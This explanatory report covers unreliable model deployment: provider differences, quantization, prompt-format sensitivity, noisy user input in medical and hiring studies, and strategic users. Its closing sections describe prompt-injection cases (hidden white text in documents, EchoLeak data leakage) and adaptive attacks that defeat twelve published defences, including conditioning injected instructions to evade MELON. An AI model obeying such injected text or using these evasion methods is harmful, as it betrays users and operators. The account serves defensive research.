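Moonshot responded to the uneven quality of Kimi K2 by publishing tests that anyone can run. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes an early version that focused on tool calls. In 2026 the company expanded the tests into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with the Kimi K2.6 model.

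According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported unexpectedly low benchmark scores, and wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of these cases. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. It also checks that callers send the model's earlier reasoning back.

The verifier first checks that a provider enforces these settings, then runs benchmarks that expose particular faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches basic image-handling errors. A mathematics test with long answers reveals damage from compression and memory errors that may not show up in short answers. Another test measures whether the model calls tools at the right times and whether the calls fit the schema. The full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so a provider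 is unlikely to repeat it after every software update.

Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other providers look unreliable. But the problem also affects other models. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied downloadable models from many providers in late 2025. They warn that a provider can appear to support a standard interface and still return wrong status codes, reject some parameters or change its field names. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

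### Numerical compression as a separate cause

A provider can format every message correctly and still serve a damaged model. Many providers use quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This rounds the numbers, and changing the prompt can't undo the rounding.

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven files, all heavily compressed versions of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, though they still produced text at normal speed without an error. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original models and got exactly the same numbers, so the compression method was at fault, not file corruption. When Patodiya used sample text to decide which numbers needed the most careful rounding, three versions of one model went from solving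 no tasks to solving between 76 and 113.

Milder compression often does little harm. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports almost no loss at 8 bits, although one 4-bit setting made its smaller model produce invalid numbers. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss and found larger losses. Six services that used 8-bit numbers or a "Turbo" mode scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9.0 points lower on another. *Token Arena* describes its reference as a 16-bit version, but Kundel states that OpenAI published most of the model only in a 4-bit format, so rounding from 16 bits to 8 may not explain the lower scores.

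*DiFR* (2025) compared five providers of the same Llama model with a reference version, and notes that heavy compression or just a different chat template could explain the differences in output. To find out which is responsible, engineers have to change one and keep the other fixed. The vLLM developer changed the prompt on the same model, while Patodiya tested different compression with the same prompt.

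### Sensitivity to harmless formatting

Even with the right template, a prompt's author still has many choices that ideally wouldn't affect the answer, such as whether to put a colon or a dash after the word "Question". The best-known evidence that they do affect it is FormatSpread, a 2023–2024 study by Sclar and colleagues. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that the study varied only details such as separators, capitalization and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points.

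Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made an even smaller change, varying only the character between these examples. It tested 30 characters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Spread in points |
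|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 45.6 |

The spread for GPT-4o overstates how general the problem was. Most characters worked fairly well, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The model averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Results also depended on the task. The spread for the 70B Llama model was only 2.6 points on a set of school science questions but about 40 on common-sense questions. Telling that model which character separated the examples raised its average on the common-sense questions from 52.2% to 77.8%.

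One explanation involves how a model represents a prompt internally. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare two prompts with the same meaning and derive an approximate limit on how far the log-probability of the correct next token can differ between them:

change in log-probability ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the internal states

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the internal state. In a small Llama model, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 to about 70 as they passed through the layers. If the distance had shrunk towards zero, the outputs would have had to agree. A high limit allows a large change in output but does not guarantee one. However, when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell. They tested only small models, with at most 4 billion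 parameters.

Researchers disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive. The 70B Llama model did slightly better than the 8B one on MMLU but worse on common-sense questions, so Su and colleagues conclude that size doesn't help. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 downloadable models and found that larger ones were less sensitive. The second study covers far more models, but it measures changes in how combinations of words affect the output score, which can occur even when the answer stays the same.

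### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded templates. They first marked the answers with common automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or looking for an exact phrase. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model expresses it. They then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

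On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points under the rigid method and 0.5 points with the language model as judge. Using the judge also made rankings of the four downloadable models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. But on mathematics questions, an automatic marking program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

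Human markers broadly agreed with the judge, but they also found that whether an individual answer was right could depend on the template. They marked answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can hide these changes when gains on some questions offset losses on others. Sadrieh similarly found that a prompt's effect depends heavily on the question, with this interaction accounting for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. An applicant who asks a single question can therefore get a wrong answer because of the template, even if average accuracy is stable.

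An answer that software can't read is also a failure in a service. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models, using five sets of formatting instructions. The average gap between the best and worst instructions was 76.3 points for Phi-4 and only 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B. When Phi-4 was asked for JSON, 85.3% of its replies began with a code fence. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%.

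Unreadable replies explain most of the differences in Mehta's data. After accounting for the model, task and instructions, a 10-point rise in the share of readable answers was associated with an accuracy gain of about 8 points. Mehta also cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which probably lowered accuracy when the instructions asked for reasoning first. Phi-4 may have been able to answer many of the questions correctly, but that wouldn't help a lender whose software expected JSON. The lender could use constrained decoding or write a parser that removes the extra marks.

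### How far current models are affected

The strongest models now handle harmless formatting changes well on short tasks. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested how well 11 models wrote database queries from descriptions in four formats. The format had no significant effect overall. The gap between a model's best and worst formats was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 12.2 points for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 9.8 and 20.1 for the five downloadable models. Each test ran once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

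*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) also found that prompt style made little difference. Across three prompt styles and 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8% and 98.6%. With scores this high, however, a weakness might show up only on harder questions.

Random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) showed models eye-test charts and asked which way the symbols pointed. Claude gave the same answer under two wordings on every chart, while Gemini did so on 75% of charts in its fast mode and 50% in its reasoning mode. But when two people sent identical requests to Claude in its reasoning mode, their results matched only 60% of the time.

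Larger changes to a prompt can still cause serious failures. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 154 contract clauses and decided whether each contained a particular promise not to sue. It was right on 92.9% without solved examples in the prompt but on only 53.9% with them, when it answered "yes" 98.7% of the time. Many developers would expect solved examples to help. Removing them changes the prompt's content as well as its format, so this isn't purely a formatting effect.

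Format can also matter more when inputs are long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five models found invented facts presented in Markdown (text with simple heading and list marks), plain text, prose and tables. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model scored at least 98% in every format. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found only 38.3% of the facts in plain text but 82% to 87% in the other formats. At about 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.7% with plain text, its best format, and 66.7% with Markdown or prose. About three-quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown were statements that it lacked enough information. Each score comes from only 20 questions asked three times, but Haiku 4.5's gap of nearly 50 points between formats is too large to dismiss.

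Eliav also gave the models long lists of writing rules. With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance rate was 15.0 percentage points lower when the rules were in a table than in plain text. The other four models' rates changed by no more than 2.5 points. Gemini often returned a fragment of what looked like its private check of the rules instead of an essay. If the lender kept its assistant's instructions in a table, switching to this model could break the assistant even though the instructions hadn't changed.

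## Untidy and incomplete input from ordinary users

Applicants can send noisy requests even when the lender's software assembles every message correctly. One might write to the assistant, "can i get a lone for a car, my sister got one from u last yr". This request fits the input contract, but it has a misspelling and an irrelevant detail about a sister, and it leaves out the applicant's income and the price of the car.

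The misspelling "lone" is corrupted content, meaning information the user supplied in a distorted form, such as a blurred photograph. The income the user never supplied is omitted content. A language model can usually tell from the surrounding words that "lone" means "loan", but it can't work out the income that way, so it has to ask, guess or answer without it.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can supply a correct answer for comparison. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent three models a scripted patient's first message, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The models understood the message despite its broken grammar and gave sensible advice about food poisoning and dehydration, but none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. Later in the script, the patient mentions having diabetes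 and skipping an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of a medical emergency.

### Typing errors and tone in patient messages

Corrupted content can change a model's advice even when every relevant fact is present. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of 61 questions about cancer care and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Five changes were mechanical, such as adding typos or extra spaces. For the other four, a small language model rewrote the message to sound unsure or dramatic, or to swap or remove the patient's gender. The changes imitate how real groups of patients write. Typos and extra spaces, for example, represent people with limited English or little experience of technology.

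GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered each question. A model can give different advice when it reads the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the original. The table covers the advice on whether to manage the problem at home, in percentage points above that baseline.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
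|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but did not clearly push it in one direction, since the 1.0-point rise in home care is within the margin of error. Lower case changed the advice slightly less often, but mostly towards home care. The study's averages for the three columns are 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points, while the simple means of the nine rows are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6. By either set of averages, a patient who should have seen a clinician was more likely to be told to stay at home.

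*LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, an MIT News article about the study, overstates this result. It reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that figure also includes advice that shifted away from self-management.

The figure for dramatic language is also less reliable, because a small Llama model rewrote those messages and may have altered their meaning as well as their tone. The same model classified all the answers. Putting a message in lower case can't remove a symptom, so the 4.6 points of wrong advice in the lower-case row are harder to attribute to a change in meaning.

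In a second test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical licensing exams, and every change lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the models read a case as a single description and 7.6 points when they learned about it over several turns, so the figures don't really support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

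Doctors seem to cope better, as MIT News reports that the same kinds of changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy in follow-up work. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares clinicians' and models' treatment decisions, cautions that some altered versions of a case may unintentionally hide or play down clinical information. A change that appears only to add noise can therefore also remove information. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also old models, and newer ones may give more consistent advice.

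Irrelevant or misleading remarks can also change a model's answer. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, in which some messages mentioned family or friends who thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high with such a remark, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively.

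### Résumés with the same qualifications

Job applicants also present the same facts in very different ways. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They wrote each résumé as bullet points and then produced four other versions. One added redundant summaries, another turned the bullets into paragraphs, a third had the polished style of AI writing, and the fourth imitated the disorder left when software extracts text from a formatted document. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a skill.

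Six small downloadable models scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared every pair of candidates for the same job and treated the one with the higher score as preferred. They counted a "flip" whenever the result for a pair differed from the result with the original bullet points.

The flip rate ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B with its proper chat template, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs but still flipped 29.6% of its decisions. With plain text instead of the template, those figures were 62.2% and 35.7%, so the wrong message format explains only part of the instability. For one of the less accurate models, the disordered layout caused the most flips (47.2%) and the redundant summaries caused the fewest (25.2%).

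A flip can correct an earlier mistake rather than introduce one. A tie that becomes a slight preference also counts as a flip, and in a fifth of the original pairs the candidates were at the same level, so neither order is wrong. On the other hand, both résumés in a pair always had the same style. Real applicants compete with people whose résumés look different from theirs, which could make presentation matter more. The study doesn't show how the larger commercial models would do.

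### Blurred and dark photographs

Photographs can be blurred, badly lit or partly out of frame. Researchers test how well image models handle such problems by adding blur, noise or darkness to clear images at increasing strengths and recording how quickly accuracy falls. Developers can also train a model on damaged copies that keep the original labels, so that it learns to give the same answer for the clear and damaged versions. This training prepares a model mainly for the kinds of damage the developers thought of, and it can't restore details the camera never captured. None of the studies of patient messages or résumés above tried the equivalent training for text.

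The conditions in which people take pictures can matter as much as the model. An early example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses in Thailand photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, whose results could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could return a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system, and found that several features of the clinics and their surroundings affected how well the model performed.

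The best time to fix a bad photograph is while the user can still retake it. If a lender asked applicants to photograph their payslips, its website could check each picture's brightness and sharpness immediately and, if it was too dark, ask for another with the lamp on. Showing an outline that the whole payslip must fill can also prevent omissions. These prompts only help if the user can take a better picture, and a nurse in a dark room with a queue of patients may not be able to.

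### What patients leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public have to describe a medical problem themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

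Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to each model. The table shows how often the participants and the models on their own named at least one relevant condition.

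| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during a participant's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models lost about 26 points when they had to rely on what participants told them. At least another 34 points were lost between the chat and the participant's answer. Details that participants left out can explain much of the first loss, but the second, larger loss came after a relevant condition had already appeared on the participant's screen.

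The control group named a relevant condition more often than all three chat groups, with odds 1.76 times as high as those of the participants with a model. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. Overall, 43.0% of their responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time and were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency.

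Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would normally ask, because patients may not know which details matter.

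In another pair of chats, one missing detail may have led GPT-4o to give the wrong advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in the scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent treatment of similar messages, but only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache started suddenly. The model could have asked the other participant how the headache started.

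The models also misread what people told them. Two of them wrote mainly about a minor term in a message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. One participant appears to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it later.

Participants also had trouble using the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two participants explained their decision partly by how human the model seemed, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

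When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tested a medical assistant only on simulated patients would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The conversations date from August to October 2024, and stronger models might ask better questions and give advice that is easier to follow, but they still depend on what people tell them.

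### Facts supplied in stages

People also describe a problem gradually. An applicant might ask the assistant about monthly payments, mention two messages later that the loan is for a used car, and only then give the price. The model eventually has all the facts, but it has already answered without some of them.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions from standard tests into smaller pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Average performance fell from 90%, when the models got everything at once, to 65%. Every model did worse, from a small Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even two turns were enough to cause a drop. When a model made a mistake early in the conversation, it usually didn't recover.

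The lender's assistant might assume a five-year loan because the applicant hasn't given a length, then keep using five years after the applicant asks for three. Resending all the facts in one message could help, since the models did well when they received everything together. However, the simulated users always supplied every fact, unlike many of Bean and colleagues' participants.

### Asking questions before giving advice

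A model can reduce omissions by asking questions. Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with four invented cases and models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ran each case with no special instructions and again with a short instruction to ask, before giving any advice, the few questions most likely to change the urgency.

The first reply contained home-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction and in none with it. Without the instruction, the models often asked questions too, but they put them after the advice in the same message, so a patient who felt reassured might stop reading before reaching them. For instance, a patient with a sore leg got tips for a strained muscle before any question about blood clots. All three models began with emergency warnings when the first message was "chest hurt", even without the instruction, so messages that sounded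 harmless were the greater danger.

Even when instructed to ask questions first, the models did not always ask the right ones. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. Hua and colleagues ran each conversation once and did no statistical tests, so the study is better evidence that an instruction can change the order of a conversation than that it makes patients safer.

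A much larger experiment found that asking users questions also improves diagnoses. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information with either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose itself. A case counted as correct if the clinician's diagnosis was among the assistant's top five. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference small enough to be chance.

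The assistant also did well with limited information. Doctors who read the same conversations were right less often than the assistant, particularly when they weren't confident in their own diagnosis. However, they had only the transcript and couldn't ask the patient more questions.

Breda and colleagues are largely Google researchers testing a Google product, and they relied on users to report what their clinician had diagnosed. Still, random assignment and real symptoms make their experiment stronger evidence that asking questions helps than Hua and colleagues' four invented cases. It doesn't show that people would act on the better diagnoses, because it scored the assistant's list of conditions. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants were often shown a correct condition but left it out of their answer.

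## Users who exploit the model for their own benefit

Some users want a particular answer whether or not it is right, unlike patients who leave out a symptom but still want the right answer. An applicant with a poor record wants the lender's approval, and a thief with stolen card details wants a bank's fraud model to let a purchase through. These users have to find an input that they can feasibly send and that produces the outcome they want.

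### Access, knowledge, cost and attempts

A threat model describes the attackers that a service's operators expect to face. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) explain in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that writing one often means working out who might want to abuse the system, what they are capable of, how they could abuse it and how much risk that creates.

An attacker's options depend heavily on what they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. Attackers with white-box access have the model itself and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. Others can only send inputs and see the model's score for each possible output. The most restricted attackers see only the final answer, as the lender's applicants do when they read "approved" or "declined".

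If the lender's website also displayed the score, an applicant with 590 points could submit two forms with incomes 1,000 apart, see that the scores differ by 2 points, and work out that overstating their income by 5,000 is enough. Without the score, the applicant has to guess, but they could start in the middle of the range and halve it after each result. They would find the smallest successful overstatement up to 40,000, to the nearest 1,000, in at most six applications.

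Limiting the number of attempts slows this down. Almeida gives the example of one insurance policy request per month, which would spread six attempts over at least five months. Another suggestion is to delay the decision by some hours, which makes it harder for people to connect what they entered with the result. Both measures inconvenience honest customers, and a determined attacker can open several accounts.

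Security engineers normally assume that attackers know how the defences work, because a defence that depends on a secret fails once the secret leaks. A loan applicant, for example, might learn the lender's rules from a former employee or an online forum.

Finally, an attack takes money, computing time or effort, for example to pay a fine or open false accounts. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the idea of a "work factor" from ordinary computer security. Perfect protection is usually impossible, so operators try to make an attack take more money, time or effort than the attacker's gain would justify.

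### Overstating income to get a loan

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, treats this kind of cheating as a game with two moves. The model's owner chooses a scoring rule, and then each person changes their record if a better decision is worth the effort or expense to them. An owner who anticipates this can choose a rule that still works reasonably well after people respond.

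Suppose approval is worth 200 to each of the lender's applicants, and each extra 1,000 of overstated income costs 5 in expected penalties. The 5 could come from a 5% chance that the lender checks the claim and a penalty of 100 for each 1,000 overstated. An overstatement of 40,000 then costs 200, so any smaller lie that secures the loan leaves the applicant better off. Since each 1,000 adds 2 points, the lie can add up to 80 points:

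points gained = points per 1,000 × value of approval ÷ expected penalty per 1,000 = 2 × 200 ÷ 5 = 80

If everyone knows the rule and is willing to lie, applicants with a true score of 520 or more can get a loan, even though the threshold is 600.

The lender could raise the threshold to 680. Applicants who lie would then need a true score of at least 600, as the lender originally intended. The table shows what happens to four applicants, depending on whether they are willing to lie.

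| True score | Honest, threshold 600 | Willing to lie, threshold 600 | Honest, threshold 680 | Willing to lie, threshold 680 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| 540 | Declined | Approved, expected penalty 150 | Declined | Declined |
| 620 | Approved | Approved without lying | Declined | Approved, expected penalty 150 |
| 690 | Approved | Approved without lying | Approved | Approved without lying |

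The higher threshold harms honest applicants with scores from 600 to 679, who lose loans they should get. An applicant with a score of 620 can still get a loan by overstating their income by 30,000, but they now face an expected penalty of 150 for a loan they could previously get without lying. Some applicants can't lie, for instance because their employer reports their salary directly to the lender. The change therefore favours applicants whose income is hard to check.

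More checks would be fairer. If the lender checks twice as many applications, each 1,000 of overstated income costs 10, the largest worthwhile lie falls to 20,000, and the threshold works like one of 560. Halving the points for stated income has the same effect on the threshold, but makes the model less accurate if income predicts repayment. Almeida accepts such a trade-off when the possible damage is large, and suggests replacing what customers say about themselves with coarser or older information from a trusted source.

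The figure of 520 is a worst case, since many people wouldn't lie for 200 and few know the exact rule, though more may learn it as word spreads. Almeida expects users to game any model they can influence and considers frequent retraining the only sustainable solution at scale, because the exploits become training examples. Retraining works slowly for loans, because the lender may wait a year or more to find out whether someone repays.

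### Adversarial examples

Academic research on attacks has concentrated on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. The best-known are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice.

Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across an image. A simplified image model might multiply each number in a picture by a constant and add up the results. A colour picture of 1280 by 720 pixels has 2,764,800 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the constants have an average size of 0.001 and an attacker moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 2,764,800 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 28, although no pixel looks different. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate which direction to move each number and take many small steps. An applicant filling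 in a dozen fields can't spread the change over so many numbers, so at least one field has to change substantially.

Researchers usually judge defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one by up to a fixed small amount. Evtimov and colleagues object that this rarely matches what real attackers can do. An attacker who can edit the pixels that reach a cloud service can usually replace the whole picture, while one trying to fool a car's camera can't edit the pixels and has to put something in front of it. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs, and by projecting false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto the road. The projections made a car stop or leave its lane, and they required no subtle calculation.

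### What attackers do in practice

Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them. The weaknesses they found were often in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data unlike anything it was built for. Even though the researchers had complete knowledge of the software and the models, their attacks seldom worked the first time. They concluded that attacks much simpler than adversarial examples were more likely at the time and just as hard to defend against.

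Almeida similarly describes credit and card fraudsters who learn by trial and error which details move a score. Once they find a weakness, they use it quickly, before the company can react. The company can therefore set an alert for sudden changes in decisions, such as a six-hour period in which the share of card purchases the bank refuses falls more than 20% below the previous week's figure. Such a drop could mean that thieves have found a way past the model.

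Neither source includes a count of real attacks. Evtimov and colleagues played the attacker in systems they don't name, and Almeida gives practical advice with mostly hypothetical examples. But the requirements of the research methods support their view. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known method for attacking language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a string of only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, far more than a thief could make with a stolen card. GCG also uses gradients, which requires access to a model's internals.

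The claim that real attackers rarely use optimisation is therefore plausible for methods like GCG. It is becoming less plausible for optimisation in general, because an attacker can now have a language model do the trial and error. The model proposes an input, reads the response and tries something else, without needing access to the target's internals. An operator who examines the successful input may be unable to tell whether a person or a program found it.

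### Hidden and open instructions to language models

An applicant can try to manipulate the lender's assistant by typing a message that contradicts the lender's instructions, such as a claim to be a manager who has authorised a lower rate. Researchers call an attempt a jailbreak when it aims to get harmful content that the developers have forbidden. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions a direct prompt injection.

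In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions for the model in a web page, email or file. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model to summarise an applicant's documents. The applicant could add white text on a white background to a letter, telling the model to describe the application favourably. The officer wouldn't see this text, but the model would receive it with the rest of the letter.

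Website owners used invisible text to raise their pages in search results long before language models existed, a tactic Almeida mentions. People have since hidden text in academic papers, which some reviewers use language models to assess. In July 2025 the news organisation Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to give a positive review in 17 papers from 14 institutions. The authors had concealed them with white text or tiny letters. The discovery shows that people with something to gain attempt prompt injection, though it doesn't show that any of these papers got a better review.

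Other indirect attacks target the person using the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became known in mid-2025. An email with hidden text could make the assistant leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Security researchers found the weakness and reported it to Microsoft, so the case shows that an attacker could have stolen data through a widely used product, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

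### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy, because most used a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program that took no account of the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response.

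Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way. Their automated attacks repeat a cycle: propose some inputs, score how close each comes to success, select the best and use them to improve the next proposals. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes to the tokens should help. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
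- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
- Search methods keep a collection of promising attacks and have a language model write variations on them.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants.

For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to defeat it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result.

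| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Every case tested |
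| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

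The standard fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the developers of MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate. These defences worked against the tested attacks but not against new ones. A common successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the model still appears to be working on that request.

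Knowing how a defence works can make attacks on it more successful, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the task normally, then runs the model again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, the user's request can't be the cause, so the material probably contains an injection. An attacker who knows this can add a condition so that the injected instructions apply only in the first run. When the search method had a description of MELON, it found such conditions quickly, and its success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

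On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The comparison slightly favours the humans, since a case counted as a success for them if any one of hundreds of people solved it.

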